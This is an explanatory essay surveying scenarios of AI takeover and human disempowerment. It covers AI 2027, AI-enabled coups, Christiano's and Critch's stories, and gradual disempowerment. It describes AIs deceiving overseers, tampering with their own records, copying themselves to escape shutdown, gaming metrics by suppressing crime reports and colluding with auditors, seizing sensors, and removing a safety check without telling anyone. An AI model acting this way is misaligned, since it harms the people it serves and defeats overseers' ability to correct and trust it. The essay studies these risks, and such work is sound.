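Competition pushes the companies to release their AIs early. While updating software that dispenses medicine in hospitals, NeuroMorph's AI removes a safety check to make the software faster, and four patients die. The company's logs show that the AI had identified the risk and told nobody. In response, Congress funds safety research, and NeuroMorph more than doubles the share of computing power it spends on safety. Elaris, which had kept its AI's reasoning readable for longer than its rivals, ends up with an AI, Elara-3, that is truly on its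 developers' side.

Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to catch it, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. In China, the copy works with DeepCent's AI, which is also misaligned, and together they produce a stronger version called Deep-2. The American government has Agent-4 and Elara-3 test each other. The results are unclear because Agent-4 has tampered with its own records, but the President orders Agent-4 shut down anyway. By then, copies of it are running in other countries. It offers itself to governments that fear American dominance, and more than a dozen start using it, some of them to control weapons.

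In this scenario, a world war would give the AIs Agent-4 and Deep-2 their best chance of taking over. Iran attacks an Elaris data center, but the United States limits its response. The two AIs had estimated their chance of a takeover at only about 10 percent, so they decide to bargain. Deep-2 gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and a third AI, Elara-3, gets the last quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies. The three AIs design a new AI to enforce the bargain and a public arms-control treaty. At first, the treaty requires countries to turn off about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power.

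Agent-4 and Deep-2 get a guaranteed three quarters of space instead of a one-in-ten chance at everything. Elara-3 would probably win a war, but unlike its opponents, it cares about the people who would die in one. An AI that is indifferent to human deaths can threaten harm that an AI on humanity's side would give up a lot to prevent.

Humans survive and spread into the galaxy, but only a quarter of it is ever open to them. Whether this is an existential catastrophe depends on what makes the future valuable. If a future with twice the resources is twice as good, people have permanently lost most of what they could have had. Someone who thinks a quarter of the galaxy is more than enough could say humanity was lucky to avoid something worse.

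Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, who both study AI takeovers, debated whether misaligned AIs would bargain with each other rather than with people in the comments on Kokotajlo (2025), *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. Davidson thinks humans have an advantage, because they can use courts and laws to make promises they intend to keep, while an AI plotting a coup is openly planning to break its word. One AI could also inform on the others. Finnveden favors offering AIs deals but doubts that people would credibly offer a large share of all future resources. He adds that people may be unable to judge which AI is telling the truth once all of them are much smarter than humans. Davidson accepts that AIs would eventually become competent enough to make useful deals while humans might not. But he points out that an AI that doesn't want much more once it has a fair amount would settle for relatively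 little, and a few people could make the offer without waiting for the rest of humanity.

### When a person gives the orders

AIs that do exactly what they are told could also end human self-government if they take orders from one person. In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025), published by Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, Alex Kastner imagines that OpenBrain's CEO fears a government takeover of the company and has an AI secretly make its successors loyal to him. Government oversight arrives a few months too late. The loyal AIs help sideline rival companies, improve the CEO's public image and become part of the military, until the President is a figurehead. The scenario assumes that developers can give AIs the goals they want but that nobody else can check those goals. Assuming AIs themselves do not take over, the team's guesses at the chance that a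 company CEO becomes dictator this way range from 2 to 20 percent. One commenter on the LessWrong version doubts that manipulating social media could shift political power that much.

Kastner draws on *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, which examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate, but loyal AIs could replace them. This could also make the regime permanent, because it would have no human soldiers who might mutiny. A human seizure of power is an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent and deprives humanity of most of its potential. Kastner's dictator presides over peace and new medicines, so it is contested whether his rule qualifies, but a crueler dictator could do far worse. The dictator might also lose power to the AIs. From the outside, an AI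 loyal to him looks the same as one that is using him, and a commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that anyone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AIs to take power.

When introducing a later scenario by Kokotajlo's team, Rodriguez and Cox describe the endings of *AI 2027* as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The slowdown ending fits that description only if the committee refuses to step down.

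### Is the story too fast, and are its governments too passive?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, noted in July 2025 that most criticism of *AI 2027* had been about its speed. By his figures, the length of tasks that AI could complete alone was doubling about every seven months, so AIs would be able to complete tasks as long as a human career by the mid-2030s. Kokotajlo and colleagues started from a faster rate because METR had found that task length was doubling about every four months from 2024 onward. Skeptics also argue that original thought may require methods nobody has discovered, in which case trends in today's tasks couldn't be used to predict when AIs will be capable of it.

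Kokotajlo replied that he and his colleagues had not expected things to go quite so fast, and that he regretted the title. When they published the scenario, 2027 was the most likely year in their forecasts for an AI that outperforms the best human coders, but their median dates ranged from 2028 to 2030. They also thought progress during 2027 could plausibly be five times slower or faster than in the story.

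Most of the scenario would still hold if it happened a few years later. The speed of progress after AI takes over coding matters more. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that people would need about 3.5 years without AI help to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. They assume that AI speeds up research 5-fold at first and 25-fold by the end, which cuts the time to about four months. If the speedup stayed at 5-fold, the step would take more than eight months, and at 2-fold it would take 21 months. The committee could then watch Agent-4 for longer before voting, and losing a two-month lead would matter less. Veld similarly thinks his own scenario could happen in 2030 or 2035 but depends on a fast rise in AI ability.

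A real government might also do more than this. By October 2027 in the story, a newspaper has published the evidence against Agent-4, Congress has issued subpoenas, and one American in five calls AI the country's most important problem. When someone suggested that the United States could protect itself by using separately developed AIs in its military, Kokotajlo replied that it would not, because doing so would slow the country down against China, officials would already have decided that OpenBrain's AIs were safe, and those AIs would be better at politics than any human.

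These reasons are persuasive for 2028, but they explain the October 2027 vote less well. At that point nobody has decided that Agent-4 is safe, and it has only begun to influence the people who will judge it. The committee has to get that decision wrong for ordinary human reasons, chiefly fear of China. The scenario treats the vote as a close call, which seems about right. A commenter on *AGI probably not 2027*, a critique of the scenario, had the opposite complaint, that its White House showed an implausible amount of foresight.

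Kokotajlo's team does not treat the race as inevitable. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the team was calling for a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China, the plan it dramatizes in *AI 2040*.

### Could people defend themselves?

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin disputes the scenario's ending but not its dates. He thinks the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses barely improve. Yet in the same scenario, medicine has cured cancer and even aging by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the plains with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and air filters in people's buildings.

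He starts with disease. He estimates that better air could cut airborne transmission to a quarter, immediate detection of infections could cut it to a third of that, and a modest boost to people's immune systems could cut it by another factor of 1.5. Together these measures would cut transmission about eighteenfold. Someone with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population with no immunity, so even measles would have difficulty spreading. Constant monitoring for unfamiliar viruses would also make a silent attack on the whole world difficult.

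Buterin makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. An AI that finds flaws in software helps attackers at first, but developers who also have one can find the flaws before they release the program. Someone a superintelligence is trying to manipulate could have a slightly weaker AI to advise them. Buterin accepts that a war with AI-designed diseases would be extremely dangerous, but thinks a good chance of partial failure might deter an AI that already has a lot to lose.

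He names three conditions for such defenses to work. The AI must not control all the local police and other forces that protect people, it must not be able to disable everyone's defenses by hacking, and it must not control information so completely that nobody bothers to prepare. In the race ending, the first and third conditions fail well before 2030. Kokotajlo therefore asks who would build the defenses. He imagines OpenBrain and DeepCent absorbing or crushing their competitors during 2028, so that every AI capable of the work serves the same misaligned goals. He thinks a safe AI six months behind would probably lose too.

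Davidson disagrees about the six months, because installing filters and building factories takes years whichever AI designs them. How much a delay matters also depends on whether AI progress accelerates. Buterin explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast that if all AIs grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between their abilities stays the same, but if growth accelerates, the leader's advantage increases. If ability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as an AI six months behind. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable.

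Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagree about whether a misaligned AI could quietly neglect the defenses that would stop it. Davidson suggests that staff could ask human experts for their own list of the fifty best projects and get suspicious if the AI had left out a good one, though he thinks it unlikely that the company would put in that much effort. Kokotajlo thinks the AI could fund plenty of impressive projects and do the crucial ones badly, and that even if a few people became suspicious, they would never convince enough of their colleagues.

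People may not build defenses even when they can. Yudkowsky asked in the same discussion why, before chatbots began to cause delusions, nobody had made an AI that could talk people out of them. Buterin concedes that getting everyone to use protective AI would be very difficult in the time the scenario allows, though he thinks protecting the politicians, officials and programmers who make the key decisions might be enough.

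Kokotajlo accepts that a real conflict would probably be messier than the clean victory in *AI 2027*, and that later dates would leave more room for defense. But even a country that survived the first attack because no AI could hack its power grid would still have to defeat an army of robots from the two largest economies. Buterin's defenses therefore look most useful before 2028 in the story, while several companies still have comparable AIs and governments can still choose who runs their security. He warns that building a single dominant AI, even with good intentions, would remove those defenses just when people might need them. Kokotajlo agrees about that danger and wants countries to govern the technology together.

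## How could AI systems that chase measurable targets push humans out of control?

In *AI 2027*, people lose control to an AI that hides its goals. Christiano's *What failure looks like* begins with AI systems that openly pursue the targets people gave them, such as profit or a low crime rate. The systems become so good at this that over some years people lose the ability to steer their society. Only the essay's second part, which ends in a sudden collapse, is about systems that seek influence for themselves.

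### What trial and error is good at

Suppose a campaign wants Bob to vote for Alice. It can test many messages on similar voters, count which ones work and send those to Bob. A friend helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants can't use this method, because the result takes years to arrive and nobody can rerun the election or measure how well the society suits Bob. The friend, or an AI that took over the job, would have to understand why a policy would do good.

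Christiano uses this example to distinguish goals that people can measure quickly from those they can't. A survey can measure within weeks how satisfied people say they are, but not whether they are living good lives. An account balance shows someone's wealth on paper, but not how much that person actually controls. Institutions already favour goals they can measure. Christiano expects machine learning to make this tendency much stronger, because it can search through far more strategies than any person could try.

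In a 2023 talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said he expects people to judge an AI's decisions by their results, even though they might prefer to judge the reasoning behind them. He expects AI systems to have seen far more data about their fields than any person has, and to work too fast for people to follow. The less people understand a decision, the more they will have to let the AI go ahead, see what happens and reward whatever turned out well.

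### Reported crime, from start to finish

Christiano briefly describes what this would do to policing. To illustrate his example with invented numbers, suppose a city has 20,000 crimes a year and victims report half of them. The city puts an AI system in charge of policing and trains it to reduce the number of reports.

At first, the system prevents crime by sending patrols to the right streets and getting broken locks and street lights repaired. The number of crimes falls to 16,000, and the number of reports falls to 8,000. Residents are safer, and the city gives the system more to run.

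After a while the easy improvements run out. The system tries a longer complaint form, and now only a quarter of victims report the crime. Reports fall to 4,000, though there is as much crime as before. The system keeps any change that lowers the number of reports, so this can happen without a plot.

Then a doctor points out that hospitals are treating as many stab wounds as ever. The city shortens the form and adds hospital records, insurance claims and a yearly survey to the target. It also penalizes the system heavily for any tampering discovered later. After these changes, preventing crime is once again the easiest way to improve the figures, and for some years the city may have the best policing in its history.

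But the system now has a reason to influence the hospital records, the insurance claims and the survey as well. By this time, other AI systems run the hospitals, the insurers and the survey company. A patch helps only if somebody notices the problem and can tell whether the patch fixed it, and the city has become too complicated for officials to do either. They ask an AI which patches to adopt and judge it by whether the complaints stop, so the repair work has also become trial and error in pursuit of a measurable goal.

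Christiano expects law enforcement in such a world to end up hiding its failures, suppressing complaints, and manipulating or coercing citizens into feeling safe. The mayor would see the best crime figures on record, and a resident who had been robbed twice would know only about those two robberies, not how common robbery is. A reform that might help would make the figures worse, so all the systems working to improve the figures would work against it.

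Companies likewise profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and investors who want to change the world have advisers who persuade them that they are doing so. Some countries slow down and fall behind economically and militarily. Educated people argue about whether anything is wrong, because many of them really are getting richer. There may never be a day when everyone agrees that people have lost control. In his interview with Daniel Filan on AXRP, Christiano compared humanity's position to that of a very rich person whose orders somehow never lead to anything, and who can't find out who is responsible.

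People survive in this scenario, so it is an existential catastrophe only if they can never regain their influence. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) gives several reasons why they might not regain it. Anyone who gives up the AI systems falls behind those who keep them, the people who profit from them lobby against change, and eventually society may be unable to function without the systems.

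### These systems are not narrow tools

The later stages of this story require AI systems that understand people and institutions and can carry out plans over months. The systems in Christiano's talk write most of the world's software, handle complicated lawsuits and run most investment firms, and they would fight any war. Readers have sometimes pictured simpler programs, like software that predicts where burglaries will happen or ranks posts in a news feed. Such a program could give a police force bad habits, but it couldn't devise a way to stop a newspaper from publishing an embarrassing survey.

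If these systems were simple programs, people could probably just unplug the faulty ones. A different objection applies to AI with general ability. An AI that can outwit a newspaper surely understands what the mayor meant by less crime, so developers might simply train it to aim for that.

An AI can understand a goal without pursuing it, and developers can reward only what they can check. For example, an AI that aims to reduce crime and one that aims to lower the recorded crime figures receive the same rewards until the two goals conflict and somebody notices. Training might produce the first kind. If it produces the second, that AI has a reason to stop people from replacing it or changing how they measure its work. If such systems succeed, the outcome counts as an AI takeover, even if none of them set out to rule.

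### When the target is to look good

Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes a society that patches its AI systems well. The systems' target, much better than a crime figure, is to make the world look good to human judges, who inspect it with the help of cameras, satellites, audits and AI assistants.

The early failures are fairly small. A factory's AI colludes with the auditors to report an excellent quarter when no revenue came in. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city because they can fake the messages coming out of it. People respond by training the systems on corrected accounts, with large penalties for fraud, and by watching the city from space. The systems learn that anything that will look suspicious next year counts against them now, and the frauds stop.

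Meanwhile, automated factories make parts mainly for other automated factories, and nobody can tell by looking whether one of them is producing ordinary goods or weapons. People train watchdog AIs to warn them of danger, but an AI trained to find frightening stories can always find one. Once people can't tell the real warnings from the false ones, they stop reacting. When they investigate, one AI auditor reports no problem, while another, trained to be more skeptical, always reports a problem that it can't demonstrate in a way they would understand.

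In the end, the AI systems seize the sensors and data centers, replace the incoming data with permanent good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. Because people had trained them to avoid plans that would cause visible trouble, the takeover doesn't show up in any report. The 2019 essay also describes a slow decline, but in this scenario the decline has a quick and possibly deadly end.

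Christiano wrote that alignment is harder in this story than he expected, society is more competent and the outcome is worse. He put the story at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. It also assumes that the AIs end up wanting what their training rewarded, which he acknowledged some researchers would find very implausible. If the AIs wanted something else and were only pretending, he would usually expect the failure to come somewhat earlier, because they would only have to make sure that people couldn't take back what they controlled, and wouldn't have to fool any sensors.

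### When the target is output

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, tells a harsher story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In it, technology companies sell software that can do a manager's job, and firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms, in fields such as mining, construction and utilities, trade more and more with one another. They become what Critch calls the Production Web, a group of companies that can keep running without anything from outside the group. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all their workers, who get generous retirement packages.

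Each company roughly tries to maximize production in its industry. People get plenty of cheap goods, which makes the companies hard to challenge in court, since a case under competition law depends mainly on whether consumers are worse off. Human-run banks are too slow for the companies, so they stop using ordinary currencies, and regulators can no longer trace their transactions. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies then gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

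Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate instead of being left behind. The ending stays the same because competition pushes in the same direction whoever takes each step. He compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. So fixing one AI or one company might achieve little, and Critch would also try to weaken the competitive pressure.

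Competition explains very well why every company adopts the software, but less well why the companies destroy the air their own shareholders need to breathe. The story attributes that to misalignment. The software's actual objectives are whatever it picked up from training on productive business practices, and the owners can't stop it. People might also lose influence to companies that obeyed their owners, but then someone could still order the companies to stop.

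Critch's faster version, the flash economy, takes months instead of years. A company releases software that negotiates deals by itself, and within 60 days dozens of automated organizations are using it. By day 150 they have deals with almost every major company, and their anonymous news sites keep the public happy. During the second half of the year, one of them starts giving away houses, eventually 100,000 a day. Early in the second year, three of them divide up the Earth and begin covering it with factories that build more factories. Each factory produces five more a day until its resources run out. If none shut down, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days, so the supply of materials would soon limit growth. The story also depends on machines that can build complex factories in about six hours, which is a much bigger assumption than software that is good at making deals.

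### What the systems can see

The three slower stories end differently largely because the AI systems in them have different targets. Researchers who compare the stories call everything in the world that affects an AI's score its "sensory window". In the Production Web the window is tiny, since the score depends on little besides output. In Christiano's 2021 story it includes cameras, audits and human opinions, and in his 2019 essay it is wider still, or at least harder to fake. A smaller window makes three things more likely.

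AI systems with cruder targets cause more warning shots before humans lose control. A factory AI that pursues only output has no reason to avoid poisoning a river, so it may well do so while people can still shut it down. If it is also penalized whenever people are upset, it will avoid poisoning the river or hide the damage. A society would have to ignore more accidents to let the cruder AI spread, so it would do so only under strong competitive pressure.

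The point of no return also comes earlier with an AI that pursues only output, because it can act as soon as people are too weak to stop it. An AI whose goal requires the world to look good has to wait until it can control everything its judges might see, which takes considerably more ability.

Extinction also becomes more likely, because people eventually become a drain on resources for an AI that pursues only output. But if the measurements cover enough of the world, keeping people alive and fairly content may be easier than faking all the evidence that they are.

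So a better measure delays the disaster and makes it less deadly, but people get fewer warnings. Whether that is better overall depends on what people do with the extra time. If the AIs can plan far ahead, people might get few warnings in any of these stories, because an AI would not commit a fraud that it expected people to discover within a year.

### Companies and bureaucracies already chase proxies

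Societies have used proxies such as profit, exam results and arrest figures without collapsing. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson compares Christiano's AI systems to hired agents, such as managers or lawyers, who always know things their employers don't. Economists have studied this relationship at length and found that agents keep some of the value for themselves, but they have not found that smarter agents are worse for the people who hire them. They usually model agents as perfectly rational and still find only modest losses.

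Hanson finds it plausible that the losses grow in proportion to the gains. If agents waste or keep a fifth of everything, an employer whose business grows from 100 to 1,000 ends up with 800 instead of 80. He also imagines a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and doubts the child would be better off with stupid ones.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson put the objection to Christiano for *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), and he partly agreed. He said people would probably be richer, but AI systems would be richer still, and people care about their share of influence over the future as well as their wealth. For example, if the world economy grew a hundredfold while people's wealth grew tenfold, everyone could live very well, but humanity's share would still fall by nine tenths. Christiano compared this to China's rise, which makes Americans richer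 unless it leads to conflict.

This answer makes the story more believable, but also milder. Carlier and Davidson thought Hanson's reading was reasonable, because the 2019 essay sounds as if life gets worse. They also report an argument from the researcher Ben Garfinkel that societies seem to have relied on more proxies since the industrial revolution, and pursued them harder, while life kept improving. Anyone who predicts that the next proxies will be ruinous has to explain what will be different.

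The main difference would be that people could no longer check the AI systems' work. Carlier and Davidson searched the economic literature and found only two papers in which the employer reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that the employer knows everything the agent might do and that courts enforce contracts. They concluded that the literature is weak evidence either way. They suggested studying rulers killed by their own guards, a less reassuring precedent than Hanson's example of a young monarch.

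Clarke notes that people eventually discovered tampering in CompStat, the crime-tracking system that New York's police introduced in the 1990s, but argues that tampering by an AI might be harder to find. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, replied that AI systems are easier to inspect than human brains, so replacing officers one by one would not necessarily make a police force harder to understand. A third commenter pointed out that you can ask a newspaper editor why a story is on the front page, but it is much harder to find out why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a post. Shah's reply is strongest if AI systems take over individual jobs and explain themselves honestly in ordinary language, and weaker if a single system replaces the whole department.

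### Could people keep improving the measures?

Developers could respond to each failure with a better measure, and Christiano accepts that this would work for a long time. If an AI fakes its results for a week, its developers can start judging that week by how it looks a month later, and then a year later. Each extension fixes every problem they have seen so far. Any remaining problem is slower or more elaborate than the earlier ones, so people have no experience of it, and they have a long record of success to reassure them.

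Correcting an AI could also teach it the wrong lesson. Suppose an AI running a warehouse falsifies its delivery times and its developers penalize it. It might learn to deliver on time, or to keep them from finding out. Both lessons would avoid further penalties equally well, and Christiano said in 2023 that he didn't know which one training would teach. He thought it very plausible that experiments would show his worry to be mistaken. If the problem was real, he thought clear experimental evidence would probably appear before a catastrophe.

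Adding whatever the old measure left out may not be enough either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a restaurant whose score rises with both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. The highest score can still come from making as many meals as possible and giving up on satisfaction. Suppose the restaurant can make either 300 meals with satisfaction at 90 out of 100, or 1,000 meals with satisfaction at zero. If a meal and a point of satisfaction count equally, the second option scores higher, by 1,000 to 390. If satisfaction counts ten times as much, the first scores higher, by 1,200 to 1,000. But if new machines then let the restaurant make 2,000 terrible meals and no more good ones, making terrible meals scores higher again. A change to the measure that works for today's AI can fail for a more capable one, though developers could rule out terrible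 results altogether if they knew how to recognize them.

AI systems could help people find better measures, and in Christiano's stories they do. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains how this could go wrong even if no AI sabotages the work. Much of alignment research involves vague tasks whose results are hard to check. AI systems doing this research could therefore produce a convincing argument that the next AI is safe, and both they and the people reading it could miss a serious mistake in it.

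People could also refuse to use AI where they can't judge its work. This would be the safest response, but it would be expensive, and any company or country considering it would worry that a less careful rival would use AI anyway. Christiano told Filan that the COVID-19 pandemic had lowered his opinion of arguments that begin "Why don't they just". Governments and the public had focused intensely on the virus and still failed to do many things that would have seemed obvious beforehand.

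Having time to respond may matter more than how clever any single fix is. Christiano's 2021 story centers on a world that goes from somewhat strange to unrecognizable in about three years. He found that pace a bit fast and guessed the change could take anywhere from three to thirty years. He thought the story would be much less frightening if it took closer to thirty, mostly because people would have time to solve these problems.

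## Could humans lose control even if every AI did what its owner wanted?

In the stories by Christiano and Critch, AI systems pursue goals that nobody meant to give them, so most of those stories would not reach catastrophe if developers could make every AI do what its owner wanted. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control even then. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes, military service and attention. If AI supplied these things instead, they could keep running while serving people less and less.

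David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist and co-author of the paper, summarized its argument as "life can only get so bad when you're needed" in an interview that the careers organization 80,000 Hours published in January 2026. Even North Korea's government has to feed its farmers and soldiers. Duvenaud would be less afraid of a machine government that still needed people than of a human government that didn't.

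### Why it helps to be useful

People influence their institutions deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy, but they also do it without trying. A firm that needs workers has to offer them something, and a government that relies on taxes does better if its citizens are healthy and educated enough to earn. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence matters more than the deliberate kind, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it. They acknowledge that states have seized property and committed genocide. But every regime so far has depended on people, which gave its subjects some power over it and limited how long it could last if it failed to meet their basic needs.

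AI could weaken people's influence as workers and as consumers. A strike achieves little if the employer can manage without the strikers, and a boycott achieves little if the boycotters account for a tiny part of sales.

Humans could lose control without anyone planning it. As in Critch's story, competition pushes firms to adopt AI, and politicians may adopt it for the same reason. *Gradual disempowerment*, a short guide from 80,000 Hours, describes what might happen next. A company's board overrules its AIs, and the share price plummets because the AIs had the better strategy. Government officials find that they no longer understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them. Signs that the systems are serving people badly appear only after that. The guide attributes this last problem to proxies, as Christiano does. Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires only the weaker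 assumption that each AI serves the firm or ministry that runs it, and that competition rewards these institutions for things other than human welfare.

### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy, and for over a century about 60 percent of national income has gone to workers. People therefore do most of the producing and most of the buying. Someone who wants coffee can get it because farmers, shippers and baristas want wages, and can pay for it with wages from their own job.

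Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody still has to know which sum to do. An AI that can do nearly all cognitive work could also do the new jobs that automation creates.

Economists' standard answer to this is comparative advantage. Even if AI is a thousand times better than people at engineering and only ten times better at filing, a company may profit most by using AI for the engineering and hiring people to file. Duvenaud accepts the principle but thinks it fails in practice, because employing someone has costs besides the wage. Even if the law allowed it, firms would not want to hire twelve-year-olds at a dollar an hour. If a person's work is worth $5 an hour to a company, but checking it and waiting for it cost $6, the company will not hire that person at any wage. Duvenaud also expects people to think it irresponsible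 to put a human in charge of anything important, such as surgery, once machines do it better.

Kulveit and colleagues describe several pressures to replace human workers with AI. A company can copy a trained AI far faster than it can train a person. It also has to pay payroll taxes and obey minimum-wage laws when it employs people, but faces few equivalent costs when it uses AI. And if students think AI will soon read medical scans, fewer will train to do it, so hospitals will need the AI sooner.

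Wages might give little warning. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it can do every task. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, suggests that people will probably compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete directly against autonomous AI. A translator might lose a contract to another translator who uses AI, which could look like ordinary competition between people.

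### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues describe culture as ideas, habits and stories that compete to spread. Some benefit the people who adopt them, as a good recipe does, and others spread at those people's expense. But even harmful ideas have so far needed living people to carry them, so those that ruined their followers tended to disappear. Duvenaud gives the extreme example of the Cathars, a now-extinct medieval Christian sect that, as he tells it, rejected violence and sex.

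If AI systems wrote, recommended and read most of what circulates, an idea could spread without doing its human followers any good. In a small example from early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, occasionally hostile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the data that companies used to train later models. Models from other companies can now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because AI systems can easily imitate it.

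AI could also speed up cultural change. Societies have spent decades learning about spam, online radicalization and the pull of social media, and they are still learning. AI systems could test new conspiracy theories or new ways to hold someone's attention much faster than people could learn to resist them.

Obedient AI would not necessarily keep humans in control. Duvenaud gives the example of clickbait. Viewers regret watching it and its makers know it is bad, but anyone who makes something more worthwhile loses viewers. If each of these people had an AI that did exactly what they asked, the result might just be more effective clickbait.

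Tom Davidson criticized the argument in detail in 2025. On culture, he objected that people would still decide what to watch and have the money to pay for it. If some people let AI-made entertainment ruin their lives, others would see the results and copy those who were doing well. Jan Kulveit replied that this treats people's wants as fixed, when culture largely creates them. He added that some people with almost no money influence the opinions of billionaires through anonymous social media accounts. Davidson answered that people would still have some control over culture because they would own the AIs that produced it. Culture seems to be the hardest part of the argument to assess, because neither side can say how strong these effects would be.

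### The state

Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed states to become more responsive to them. A state that wants skilled workers has to build schools, and one that wants a motivated army has reason to give its soldiers political rights. Duvenaud thinks liberal democracy spread over the last two or three centuries largely because countries that gave people freedom and property grew faster.

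Oil-funded states, which political scientists call rentier states, offer only a partial test because no state has yet been able to do without its people altogether. Their governments can get by without taxing most people and can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. Duvenaud's example is Saudi Arabia, where citizens have little political influence. Norway is a counterexample, since it has remained democratic through decades of oil wealth. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it still needs Norwegians to run the country.

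Soldiers and police might refuse to help with the coups that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, partly because they have families among the people they might have to shoot. Duvenaud adds that if somebody goes on the radio today and claims to be the new president, people can phone soldiers they know and ask whether it is true. With an automated army, power would belong to whoever had administrator access. Kulveit and colleagues also worry about states in which nobody attempts a coup. If AI drafts and interprets the laws, they may become so complicated that citizens need an AI to tell them what their rights are, even though people would still vote and ministers would still sign documents.

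Voters might well object, and Duvenaud expects politicians to promise them that people will stay in charge. He doubts politicians would keep those promises while competing with other countries, and says that nobody held a referendum on building nuclear weapons.

### How trouble spreads between them

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, the state and culture can damage one another through the same connections that might let a healthy one correct a bad one. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to influence both laws and attitudes. A company that gains from replacing people with AI would have similar reasons to campaign for more automation, and more money to do it with each year.

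Attempts to preserve human control in one part of society can also weaken it in another. If AI takes most jobs, the government could tax AI companies to pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a government that no longer needs them. If the government protects people from manipulative AI-made culture, it gains more power over what they see and think. Giving voters more direct control of the government would help only if the culture that shaped their opinions was still healthy.

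This matters for plans to share the wealth. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) classify the main proposals for universal redistribution after artificial general intelligence (AGI). They warn that without redistribution, people with few savings could be unable to support themselves, but they set aside how the state would raise the money. Kulveit and colleagues instead ask why a state that could raise the money would keep handing it out.

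The connections between the economy, culture and the state can also work in people's favor. Davidson notes that all three start out fairly good for people, and that it isn't obvious why they would make one another worse rather than keep one another good. Tobacco also illustrates this, since many governments eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and restricted advertising. But that took decades, and most of the doctors, judges and voters who brought it about did not depend on tobacco companies for their income.

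### Richer, but with a smaller share

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks, though they may live better than ever, as in Christiano's answer to Hanson's objection. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms.

To see how the first can happen, suppose that spending directed by people starts at 100 and grows 2 percent a year, while activity directed by AI starts at 10 and grows 30 percent a year.

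| Year | Directed by people | Directed by AI | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 91% |
| 5 | 110 | 37 | 75% |
| 10 | 122 | 138 | 47% |
| 15 | 135 | 512 | 21% |
| 20 | 149 | 1,900 | 7% |

After ten years people are 22 percent richer, but they direct less than half of the economy. After twenty years they are almost 50 percent richer and direct about 7 percent of it. Nobody has had a pay cut, and someone who looked only at living standards would think things were going well.

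With the same figures, relative disempowerment could also become absolute, because land is limited. If people and AI systems spend the same fraction of their budgets on land, and its price adjusts until all of it has a buyer, people's share of the land falls from 91 percent to 7 percent over twenty years. They can buy more of anything that factories can make, but they have far less land. In practice, the law might protect their homes and farms, and AI systems might want much less land than this assumes.

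Duvenaud expects the early period to be pleasant for most people, with cheap goods and very good services. He sees the danger coming later, once the machine economy has doubled so many times that land or energy is scarce again. He imagines living with his family on an acre of land while the rest of society comes to see this as "criminally decadent" because the same acre could support millions of digital minds. He adds that property taxes already push some retired people out of houses that have become too valuable, and that many people approve.

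Kulveit and colleagues compare relative cultural disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America today. Indigenous artists have better tools and larger audiences than before, but their cultures have little influence on the states they live in. In the absolute version, people can no longer understand or benefit from most of the culture around them, or other systems use them as pawns in cultural conflicts. For the state, the relative version is a safe, efficient country where elections change very little, and the absolute version is a government that treats its people as a nuisance or a threat. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could eventually lead to extinction, but only through further steps.

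### Wouldn't a loyal AI warn its owner?

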